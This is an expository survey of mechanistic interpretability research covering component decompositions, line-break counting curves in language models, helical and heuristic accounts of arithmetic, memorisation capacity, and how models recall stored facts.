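Given the words "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The team searched for the components involved in this one prediction and found 150 when they required the result to withstand damaging removals.

Two main paths run through these components. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the position where the model predicts the pronoun, and there it favours "her". When a component at the end of this path is removed from the full model, "his" becomes the most likely word. The other path detects the verb "lost" and favours pronouns such as "her" that can follow it.

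Without the requirement to withstand damaging removals, the search returned only six components, nearly all from the same two paths. With only these six, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above its original probability. It still produced "her" when the team changed "princess" to "lady". From the outputs alone, someone might conclude that these six components were the whole mechanism and that the rest interfered with it.

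A search for damaging combinations of the other components reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. With the set of 150 components, a similar search reduced it only to 0.443. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six components can produce the right word but don't suppress other paths that favour different words. The short account is therefore correct about what is enough to produce "her", but it doesn't describe everything the model does to produce it.

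The same analysis of "The prince lost" found 160 components, including 95 of the 150 found for the princess sentence, at the same positions. A search without the stricter requirement again found six. When the team ran the princess sentence with only the six components from the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model follows a short rule, "predict the male pronoun unless there is evidence of a woman". Such a rule would cover many sentences, but the team tested it on very few. They did not try to explain the full set of 150 components.

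### Editing the model by hand

People who understand how a machine works should be able to change it predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. They found a component that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but not to the same character elsewhere. They changed the component's outgoing pattern to favour the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

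The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. The team compared it with LoRA, a common method that trains a small adjustment to a model's weights. An adjustment trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects on the text around emoticons than the edit did, but more on text in general. One trained on 947 examples did better than the edit on both measures.

The team correctly predicted what changing one component would do, without training the model on examples of the new behaviour, which is modest evidence of understanding. But they chose the task because the model seemed to have a few components that dealt only with emoticons, and many behaviours may not have such specialised components. LoRA's better performance doesn't count against their understanding, since trial and error can produce a good adjustment that nobody understands. Success at changing a model is therefore a poor measure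 of how well people can explain it.

### Short lists and short computations

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of the parameters a network uses is not a short description of what it computes with them. Naming 205 components out of 10,000 takes about 1,400 bits, but the list shows only which components matter for one token, not how they act together. When two components feed the same unit, their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects, as with *a* and *b* in the three-unit network.

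The team's diagrams of paths don't fill this gap. They show estimates of how strongly one component influences another on a particular prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone. The team has started to study how components interact inside units and reports encouraging but preliminary results. They also say they lack a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

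The full set of components isn't short either. Each component consists of between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 of them contain between 15 million and 38 million numbers. They replace about 28 million weights. The decomposition greatly shortens the list of parameters for any one token, but the whole catalogue is about as long as the network.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a way to calculate when such a rearrangement is worthwhile. They require that people can derive the behaviour of the whole from the explanations of its parts and the way the parts connect. The explanation of each part must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen margin of error. This excludes empty labels such as "a mathematical function". Among explanations that pass, they prefer the one with the smallest total:

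total length = connections + parts + interpretation

The first two terms are the bits needed to describe how the parts connect and what each one computes. The third is the number of bits needed to relate the parts to ideas people understand. Rearranging a network into a shorter form shortens the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits on connections and parts as it adds for interpretation.

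Suppose a new arrangement shortens the description of a layer from 100,000 bits to 60,000. If the number of bits needed for interpretation rises from 20,000 to 50,000, the total falls by 10,000. If it rises to 70,000, the total grows by 10,000. New connections can also cancel a saving. Dividing one 1,000-bit part into ten 50-bit parts saves 500 bits, but if the new connections take 600 bits to describe, the description grows by 100.

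Nobody can directly measure the effort of interpretation, since it depends on what a person already knows. Gauderis and colleagues therefore suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure people are likely to understand, such as sparse ones. They prove that if this code and the effort of interpretation rank arrangements in the same order, shortening the network always shortens its explanation too. The proof is sound, but using it requires knowing that the two rankings agree, and the paper includes no experiment showing this for any language model.

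Their formula still helps identify what the parameter components would have to achieve. Since the components take about as many numbers as the original weights, nearly all the benefit must come from the last term. If the components acted separately, the interpretation could be short, with a few words about each of 10,000 components. If people also need an account of how the components combine, as the 150 components behind "her" suggest, the interpretation could become the longest part of the explanation.

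## Continuous quantities in language models: one curve or many features

Researchers can sometimes replace a catalogue of features with a much shorter description of the same activations. The best-documented example concerns line breaks. Much of the text that language models learn from, such as computer code, emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives only tokens, with no record of how many characters each one contains.

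Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model continues the line.

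This behaviour depends on the number of characters so far, the width of the lines and the length of the next word. The team wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

### Ten features for one count

The team began with a sparse dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of them respond to the number of characters since the last line break. Each covers a range of counts, and the ranges overlap and widen as the count grows. On the word "called", for example, two features were active, one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and one for roughly 45 to 65. Mice have brain cells that work similarly, each active in one part of the animal's surroundings.

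To see how the features fit together, the team averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions account for 95 percent of the variation among these averages. In those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and the position along the curve gives the count. The ten features lie along this curve, and combining two or three neighbouring features reproduces the points between them, with slight kinks near the features.

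The curve that represents the count needs only six dimensions and still keeps neighbouring counts distinct. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line would work badly, because 150 points on it would either be too close together to tell apart or stretch to enormous values at the far end. A straight-line fit to the activations does account for 98.5 percent of the variation in the count, but a curve that twists as it advances can also produce a fit this close.

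A simplified version with three circles shows how this works. Suppose that each character moves the count 2.4 degrees round one circle, 4.8 degrees round another and 7.2 degrees round a third. Two coordinates per circle make six dimensions. The similarity of two counts is the average of three cosines:

| Difference between counts | Circle 1 | Circle 2 | Circle 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
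| 5 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| 50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 75 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

The similarity drops below zero, rises again and then falls. The team found such ripples in the model's activations and showed that they appear whenever many points must fit into a few dimensions while staying close only to their neighbours. Waves like these describe the real curve almost as well as any six directions could, falling slightly short because they ignore the widening of the ranges.

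### Changing the count inside the model

To check whether the model uses the curve, the team removed the curve's directions from one early layer. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions. Removing the curve's directions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

They then changed the count at the end of the line about aluminium. In three neighbouring early layers, they replaced the part of the activations that represented 42 characters with the average for another count. To keep the line consistent, they set the count at the previous word, "also", six characters lower. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

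The character count is imprecise. The team trained probes, simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from the activations, to identify the exact count after the model's second layer. Their typical error was five characters.

### Turning one curve against another

The model also has to represent the line width. The token for a line break activates a separate family of features, which respond to the length of the line that just ended. These features lie on their own curve.

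Attention heads compare the two curves. Each of the several heads in an attention layer converts the current token's activations into one list of numbers and each earlier token's activations into another, then gives most attention to the earlier tokens whose lists best match the current one. Some heads, which the team calls boundary heads, rotate the curve for the count so that each count matches a slightly greater line width. When the line is nearly full, these heads attend strongly to the last line break.

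Suppose a head in the version with three circles shifts the count by eight characters by turning the circles 19.2, 38.4 and 57.6 degrees. For lines of 50 characters, the match is −0.20 at a count of 20, 0.49 at a count of 30, and 1.00 at a count of 42. The same turn also gives a match of 1.00 at a count of 72 for lines of 80 characters. If the model represented both quantities on straight lines, the head could only multiply them. A count of 42 would then score 2,100 for lines of 50 characters and 4,200 for lines of 100, although the longer line has far more room left.

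In the 2026 archival version of the paper, Gurnee and colleagues report how well the curves match on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Before the turn, the best match is about 0.25 and occurs where the count equals the width. After it, the best match is nearly 1 and occurs where the width is slightly greater than the count. Another head in the same layer, picked at random, showed almost no such pattern.

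The model needs several boundary heads to measure the remaining space. One gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The output of a second changes most between 5 and 15 characters, and that of a third between 10 and 20. Adding the three outputs produces a curve in two dimensions that distinguishes values across the whole range. When the team moved the model's estimate along this curve, the model's prediction of a line break changed.

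### Whether the next word fits

Later layers represent the number of characters left and the length of the likely next token in directions almost at right angles to each other. We can picture these two quantities as the axes of a graph. With 8 characters left, " tin" fits because it has 4 characters, counting the space, but " aluminum" does not because it has 9. The two words lie on opposite sides of the diagonal where the quantities are equal, so a single straight boundary can separate the words that fit from those that do not.

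The team tested such a boundary on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it should not, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91 percent of the time. The errors came partly from the boundary and partly from the model's predictions of the next word. Some features also combine the two quantities. The most influential feature in the aluminium example is active when the next word would exceed the limit, and it favours a line break over "aluminum".

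Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model handles words that span several tokens, or how it computes a single line width from earlier lines of different lengths.

How the model computes the count is also less tidy than how it uses it. Attention heads in the earliest layers each follow a rule of thumb. One attends to the last line break for about four tokens and, since an average token has about four characters, contributes an estimate of about 16 characters. It then switches to a larger estimate, and it corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at other points. The output of each first-layer head lies nearly on a straight line, and only the sum of these outputs forms a curve. Five of these heads account for 93 percent of the variation in the count, and 11 heads from the first two layers account for 97 percent. Although the curve is a short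 description of the result, the description of how the model builds it is still a list of heads.

### The complexity tax

The features and the curve describe the same representation of the count, apart from the dictionary's reconstruction errors, but the features give a reader more to keep track of. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the burden of understanding a model through many small pieces and interactions when a simpler structure is present. They still consider a true description in terms of features a considerable achievement.

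Using a curve shortens the description of the count only slightly, since six directions are not many fewer than ten features. It shortens the description of the connections much more. Suppose ten features represent the count and another ten represent the line width. Describing how one boundary head compares them takes 100 numbers, one for each pair, and describing three heads takes 300. With the two curves, once a reader knows their shapes, a single shift summarises what each head does.

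The curve also fills gaps that the separate features leave. An entry that reads "active between 35 and 55 characters" does not show what happens at 47, or how the head treats an untested line width, but the curve shows both. The curve also led the team to a prediction that a list of features would not have implied. After finding one boundary head whose output was almost straight, they predicted that there had to be others to supply the curvature, and then found them.

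However, knowing the curve was not enough to predict one of the model's mistakes. The team found that in other kinds of text, some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which are used as a divider in lists of changes to code. When the team inserted "@@" into the aluminium example without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried only moderately reduced the probability of a line break from its original 0.79. The few that disrupted the prediction mostly came from code. Picking these out in advance would have required separate facts about what the heads do in other text.

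### What it took to find the curve

The team first used only probes and activation replacements, without the dictionary, and made little progress. They did not know that the model represents the count and the line width separately, or that the width appears only at line breaks. They used some probes to look for a mixture of quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, and they assumed a straight line in their first probes.

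The features showed the researchers which quantities to look for, but dozens of features seemed related to line breaks, and the researchers couldn't tell how they differed by reading the texts that activated them. The differences became clear only when the researchers tested the features on artificial texts in which they knew every count.

To draw the curve, the team then needed a number for every token. A computer can count characters, but nobody has a similar scale for most of what a sentence means. The catalogue of features had led the team to the rule, and it was also their only description of the parts of the behaviour that involve meaning, such as the choice of "aluminum" as the next word. They say that searching for curves takes a lot of researchers' time, and they hope for methods that find such structures automatically.

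### Attempts to repeat the result

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders cannot check the curve directly. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech repeated part of the study with models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the line breaks.

The results depended more on model family than on size. GPT-2 models predicted between 12 and 20 percent of the breaks, while Gemma-2 models predicted between 71 and 78 percent. The largest GPT-2 model reached 19.7 percent, while the much smaller Pythia-410m reached 63.8 percent. Sinii and Balagansky attribute this gap to differences in the training data. The better models generally had smooth curves ordered by position, while the curve in GPT-2 was much less regular.

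| Model | Layer with the best fit | Variation in the count explained by a straight-line fit | Variation among the averages in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 87% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 85% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 79% | 97.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 49% | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 36% | 78.8% |

Unlike in Claude, three directions are enough for most of the curves in the open models, and the count is always easiest to read somewhere after the first two layers. T-Tech also found many features that peak at particular counts, and showed that in Llama and Gemma-2 these features span nearly the same curve as the full activations. The automatic labels often did not describe what the features do.

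This is good evidence that such curves are common, but the study did not reproduce the whole mechanism. Every line had the same maximum width, so a count of 100 always meant about 50 characters left. The data therefore cannot distinguish a curve for the count from one for the remaining space. The study also did not alter the activations or examine the boundary heads.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for curves for other quantities in two Gemma-2 models and one Qwen3 model. For the column of a table and the number of open brackets, one direction accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation among the averages. Indentation in code needed two or three directions. The size of numbers in ordinary text, measured in digits, needed four or five and showed no clear order.

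The result for brackets is weaker than it looks. In the smaller Gemma model, the averages for depths of 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and only the average for depth 0 differs clearly, so the single direction may mostly separate text with no open brackets from text with some. Probes also identified the exact depth in new text only 53 to 57 percent of the time.

Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when a model can read the quantity from the current token, but not when it has to gather information from several places. That explanation is doubtful. The same closing bracket can occur at any depth, so the token alone does not determine the depth. Claude's character count forms a clean curve even though it depends on every token in the line. When Bassi and Tomar replaced activations, they tested whether a probe could still read the quantity, but not whether the model's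 answers changed.

### Numbers on a helix

The failure to find a curve for the size of numbers seems to contradict an earlier result on arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of the 10,000 sums right. Each number in this range is a single token, so the models don't have to combine digits from several tokens. Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into separate digits, which may be one reason the two studies differ.

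According to this account, the models represent a number *a* by nine values. One is proportional to *a*. The other eight are the cosines and sines of

360° × *a* / *T*, for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each *T* is the period after which an angle repeats. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, and here four circles share one line.

A model can add 36 and 59 by adding their angles, as the small networks do in modular addition. At period 10, the angles are 216 and 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the angle for 5. At period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 degrees is the angle for 95. The numbers 95 and 195 have the same angles on both circles, but they have different positions along the straight part of the helix.

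Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix in GPT-J by changing the first number in a sum and then restoring its original activations. Restoring all of them raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 on average. Restoring only the part that fits the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much. A general-purpose fit with the same number of directions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect.

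They also traced the steps through the layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. They suspect it uses the trigonometric formulas for the sum of two angles.

### A bag of heuristics

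Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had argued instead, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple heuristics, rather than by following a single procedure or memorising the answers. In 226 − 68, for example, one unit is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Other units respond to other patterns, such as both numbers being odd. The correct answer, 158, gets the highest score because enough of these small contributions add to it.

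The team found a circuit that reproduced 96 percent of the models' performance on problems they had answered correctly, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the later layers of Llama 3 8B, about 200 units per layer, roughly 1.5 percent of each layer's total, were enough. The team then checked automatically whether each important unit matched any of a set of predefined patterns. A unit matched a pattern if the problems that activated it overlapped sufficiently with the problems that fitted the pattern. For each operation, 91 percent of the 3,200 most important units matched at least one pattern. About 45 percent of the important units for an operation mattered only for that operation.

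### Whether the two accounts conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) places these studies in opposing camps. They cover overlapping but different ground:

| | Helix | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B |
| Operations | Addition, with shorter tests of five other tasks | Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division |
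| Numbers | 0 to 99 | Up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B |
| Fit to single units | Formulas for 4,587 units in GPT-J keep about 75% of the performance of the real units | 91% of the top units match a pattern |

The two percentages in the last row can't be compared directly, because one measures how well a model still adds when formulas replace the inputs to its units, and the other is the share of units with a recognisable pattern.

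The same unit can fit both accounts. Suppose a unit's input is the cosine of 36° × (*a* + *b* − 5). It is 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, 0.31 when it ends in 3 or 7, and negative for other endings. A catalogue could record this unit as a heuristic for sums that end in about 5, but it is also one reading from a circle with a period of 10. Similarly, a unit with a period of 100 that peaks at 60 looks like a heuristic for answers near 60. The helix account also predicts a second peak at 160, which a heuristic for a single range does not, so researchers can tell the two apart by testing larger sums.

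For sums of two small numbers, the heuristics may largely be a catalogue of what single units do with the helix. This agreement does not extend to all arithmetic. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix restored only 66 percent of the effect of the full activations, less than the general-purpose fit did. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that models may use other structure for other tasks and that their procedure for addition may be one of several working together. They found weaker evidence for it in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of their three models. The claim that no single procedure explains all four operations therefore still stands.

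*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) notes that removing the arithmetic units severely damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities largely intact. This result does not show whether the units are separate heuristics or parts of one procedure, because both accounts predict it.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than going round a circle of 12 months. Its features have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition. In layer 18, the team found 28 units, about 0.2 percent of the layer's total, that take part in all the tasks they tested. These units fall into separate groups, each of which computes the sum for one period.

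This supports the view that a list of units and a trigonometric rule can describe the same mechanism. A catalogue could list each of the 28 units, but their periods explain why the units exist and which part of the computation each one does. The finding covers only addition in one model, so it doesn't show whether the units for multiplication and division fall into similar groups.

Larger numbers may need further rules. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that receive a number such as 347 as one token. It also reports that Štefánik and colleagues found that models answer more accurately when their representation of the answer is closer to regular waves. Departures from the waves may help explain the models' mistakes.

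### When a curve is available

A curve can replace a list of features only if the quantity is ordered, like a character count, or repeats, like the last digit of a number. The failure of the shuffled helix shows that the order matters and that a flexible formula cannot fit a useful curve to just any set of numbers.

The model also has to treat neighbouring values alike. Lines of 42 and 43 characters have almost the same room left, so similar activations are useful for both. Where neighbouring values differ in an important way, the curve can break. In GPT-J, the activations jump between 99 and 100, where numbers gain a third digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix only to numbers below 100.

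Even where both conditions hold, one curve does not cover every quantity. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examined several kinds of ordered words in a language model. Adjectives of size, up to "enormous" and "gigantic", formed the tightest order. Each kind of word had its own set of directions, and the model had no general direction for order. Researchers therefore have to find each curve separately, and the curves form a catalogue.

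Many lists have an order that does not help predict their entries. Alabama comes just before Alaska in the alphabetical list of American states, but knowing that Alabama's capital is Montgomery does not help anyone work out that Alaska's is Juneau. A curve through all fifty states in alphabetical order would need a separate point for each capital, so describing it would take at least as long as listing the capitals.

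## Stored facts that no rule generates

Language models store many facts, such as the state capitals, that cannot be derived from a rule. A complete explanation of a model must include these facts, which limits how short the explanation can be.

### A million birthdays

Suppose a network takes a person's name and returns their birthday, and it is right about a million people. If we ignore 29 February, a birthday can be any of 365 days. Specifying one takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so a million birthdays take about 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte.

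A complete description of a network that has memorized a million birthdays has to let a reader work out every one of them, so it also describes the list. By the counting argument that applies to tables in general, fewer than one in a million of the possible lists has a description that saves more than 20 bits over writing the list out. Unless the birthdays follow some pattern, a complete description of the network therefore needs about 8.5 million bits, however well researchers understand the network's parts.

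Real birthdays follow a faint pattern, since births are more common at some times of year. If 55 percent of birthdays fall in one half of the year, a code that uses this fact saves about 0.007 bits per person, or roughly 7,000 of the 8.5 million bits.

The obvious short description is that the network returns everyone's correct birthday. A reader with a register of births can use it to work out any answer, but the register contains the 8.5 million bits that the description leaves out, just as the sine law needs a separate list of refractive indices. Such a description works for facts that people can look up elsewhere, but it fails where the network is wrong. If the network gives the wrong day for 1,000 of the million people, naming each person takes about 20 bits and stating the network's answer takes another 8.5, so listing the errors adds about 28,000 bits. For a real language model, the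 description would also have to list whose birthdays the model has learned.

### How many facts fit into a network

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used biographies of invented people to measure how many facts a model can store. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, which together take 47.6 bits. The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, which added no bits because it was always the city of the employer's headquarters.

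They trained models from scratch on the biographies, then measured the probability each model gave to the correct names and facts, ignoring the filler words in between. These probabilities can be converted into bits of stored information. A model that gives the right birthday a probability of 1/365 has stored nothing about it. If the probability is ½, the model is one yes-or-no answer, or one bit, short of knowing the birthday, so it has stored 7.5 of the 8.5 bits needed to specify it. Adding up these amounts gives a lower limit on the information in the model.

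The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with one million to half a billion parameters when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, the figure fell to about 1 bit.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token takes 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704. The team measured how many fewer bits were needed to describe the training data with the trained model than without it, and repeated this with more and more sequences until the saving stopped growing. For one model with 6.86 million parameters, the saving levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. The overall estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter, although single models ranged from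 2.9 to 3.9.

Morris and colleagues describe the earlier estimate as a product of quantization (rounding the parameters), but Allen-Zhu and Li obtained their 2 bits from models at ordinary precision and tested rounding separately. The difference more likely comes from the tasks. The models of Allen-Zhu and Li also had to learn to write English sentences and to recognise the same fact in many wordings, yet only the names and facts counted towards the total, whereas every token of the random sequences counted. Training also differed. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences each, so a model trained on 36,000 sequences would have seen each sequence about 57,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would have raised their figure, and neither study separates these causes.

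*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two better-known estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits, which looks too narrow given the 0.78 result.

| Measurement | What the network stores | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a million birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|
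| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.6 | 2.4 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | Facts about invented people | 2 | 4.3 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | Facts about invented people | 1 | 8.5 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 11 million |

By any of these figures, a million birthdays would take up a tiny part of a model with billions of parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Lu and colleagues, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, are less optimistic. They estimate that storing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

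The capacity figures also limit how short a complete description of a model full of patternless facts can be. At 16 bits each, 7 billion parameters take up 112 billion bits. If they store 2 bits of such facts each, or 14 billion bits in total, no complete description of the model can be shorter than an eighth of the size of its parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the limit is more than a fifth. Rounding already achieves part of this saving. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding parameters from 16 bits to 8 lost almost no capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Nobody knows how close real models are to full capacity.

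### Looking for the athletes' sports

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its attempt to find out how a model recalls one small set of facts. Neel Nanda, who had earlier led the study of modular addition, led the project. The team had a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters complete prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Recording which of the three sports an athlete plays takes at most 1.6 bits, so the whole list takes at most about 2,400 bits.

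The team could explain the route the information takes. The first attention layers copy the athlete's first name to the position of the surname. Five layers of ordinary units then turn the combined name into activations from which a simple probe can read the sport. Later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. When the team removed most of the other early computation, those five layers, with about 50,000 units, still gave the right sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes.

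The team could not explain how those units get from the name to the sport. One hypothesis was that single units recognise whole names in one step. If so, the five layers should work side by side, but later layers depended on what earlier ones had computed. Another was that the first layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, unlike the code for any other name, and that later layers look up the code. Arbitrary codes carry no information about sport, so a probe on the middle layers should do no better than chance, but its accuracy improved steadily from layer to layer.

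Nanda's team thinks a weaker version of this second hypothesis may be partly true, but found it very hard to test and largely gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of one person's full-time work. They acknowledge that 1,500 facts are few compared with 50,000 units, so many different accounts could fit the same data.

### Why memorisation may leave no steps to find

Google DeepMind's team argues that this failure is unsurprising. In pure memorisation, as they define it, knowing the other answers helps with a new one only by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing which team LeBron James plays for doesn't reveal which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

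A network that generalises can represent properties that many inputs share and that help it find the answer, such as the edges in a photograph. In pure memorisation, by definition, the inputs share no properties that help. The activations between an athlete's name and the answer can therefore represent only something irrelevant, such as the first name George, or an arbitrary mixture of individual athletes.

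Suppose one unit has the value 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, while another has the value 1 for James and 4 for Judge. If the score for basketball is the first value minus the second, James gets 2 and Judge gets −3. The score is correctly positive for James and negative for Judge, although neither unit responds to basketball. Each unit amounts to a lookup table, and training has adjusted thousands of these tables until their sums give the right sport for each athlete. On this argument, the only full explanation is to write out the table of athletes and sports.

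The argument is convincing about steps that have a meaning of their own, but it doesn't show that the storage has no describable method. Programmers often store records under meaningless codes and can still explain exactly how their programs find them. The DeepMind team accepts that researchers could look for such a method. For example, each unit might produce a weak prediction, and the network might add the predictions up. But researchers who refute one such hypothesis can always propose a slightly different one.

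Researchers have since tried to write this kind of storage by hand, for networks with one layer of units and facts with random answers. In one scheme, each answer has its own set of units, and the weights keep them all at zero when that answer is correct. A wrong answer usually has at least one active unit, which counts against it. The recipe for choosing the weights is short, so people can understand how this network stores patternless facts. But when the required accuracy is 90 percent, the handwritten network holds about a tenth as many facts as a trained one of the same size, and nobody has shown that trained networks use the same method.

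### The procedure of recall and its contents

The procedure a model uses to recall a fact may have a short description: find the subject, fetch its attributes, and select the one that the prompt asks for. That description doesn't include the facts themselves, which still need to be listed.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions in the prompt to study how language models recall facts. They found that information about the relation, such as "plays the sport of", reaches the final position before information about the subject. According to the summary of such studies in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), layers of ordinary units first add many attributes to the activations for the subject, a step that depends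 mostly on the subject's name. Attention heads then extract the requested attribute.

The selection is less tidy than this summary suggests. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. Some attention heads retrieve an athlete's sport even when the prompt is about something else. If one mechanism favours everything connected with the Colosseum and another favours all countries, Italy gets the highest total because both favour it. This account is still short, but it doesn't include the location of any particular building.

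*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) offers the clearest evidence that the procedure for recalling facts can be separated from the facts. In a small transformer trained on random facts, the numbers that represent each subject hold all its attributes, and a layer of units selects one of them. In a simplified version, a person's first two numbers might give the sport and the next two the country. If the person's numbers were 1, 0, 0, 1, the network would return 1, 0 for a question about sport and 0, 1 for a question about country.

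The researchers then froze the layer of units, replaced every fact with a new random one, and wrote the new facts into the subjects' numbers. Without further training, the frozen layer selected the new facts with substantial accuracy. It had therefore learned a general way to select attributes instead of storing the old facts. However, this result depends on the network's design. When the researchers fixed the subjects' numbers at random values, they could no longer read the attributes from those numbers, so the network had to store any facts it learned in its other parameters.

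A network can also store facts without a usable way to recall them. When each invented person's biography had only one fixed wording, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored nearly as many bits per parameter as before. But their earlier work had shown that models trained on such text can repeat the biographies word for word and still fail almost completely to answer questions about the facts in them.

### Relations that one linear map can read

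For some kinds of fact, researchers can replace much of the recall procedure with a single calculation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested 47 relations, such as that between musicians and their instruments. They looked for a linear map from the activations for the subject to the activations that determine the answer. In a linear map, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

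The team estimated each map from eight examples and applied it to other subjects. For 48 percent of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. The team could also run a map backwards to calculate what change to the activations for Miles Davis would switch the model's answer for his instrument from trumpet to guitar. Such changes often produced the new answer, so the maps capture something the model uses.

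Linear methods worked poorly for other relations. The model GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6 percent of the time. The team suggests that there may be too many possible names for one layer to represent linearly.

A linear map for capitals or instruments reads out facts that the model's early layers have already supplied. It worked much worse on the activations that represent a subject before those layers have processed it. The map is also long. GPT-J has 4,096 activations at each position, so a complete map contains nearly 17 million weights, while a list of 200 capitals takes only about 1,500 bits for a reader who already has their names in another order. The map is useful because the same calculation works for many subjects, including ones that weren't used to estimate it. An explanation can use the map to describe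 how the model retrieves the facts, but it must still list the facts themselves.

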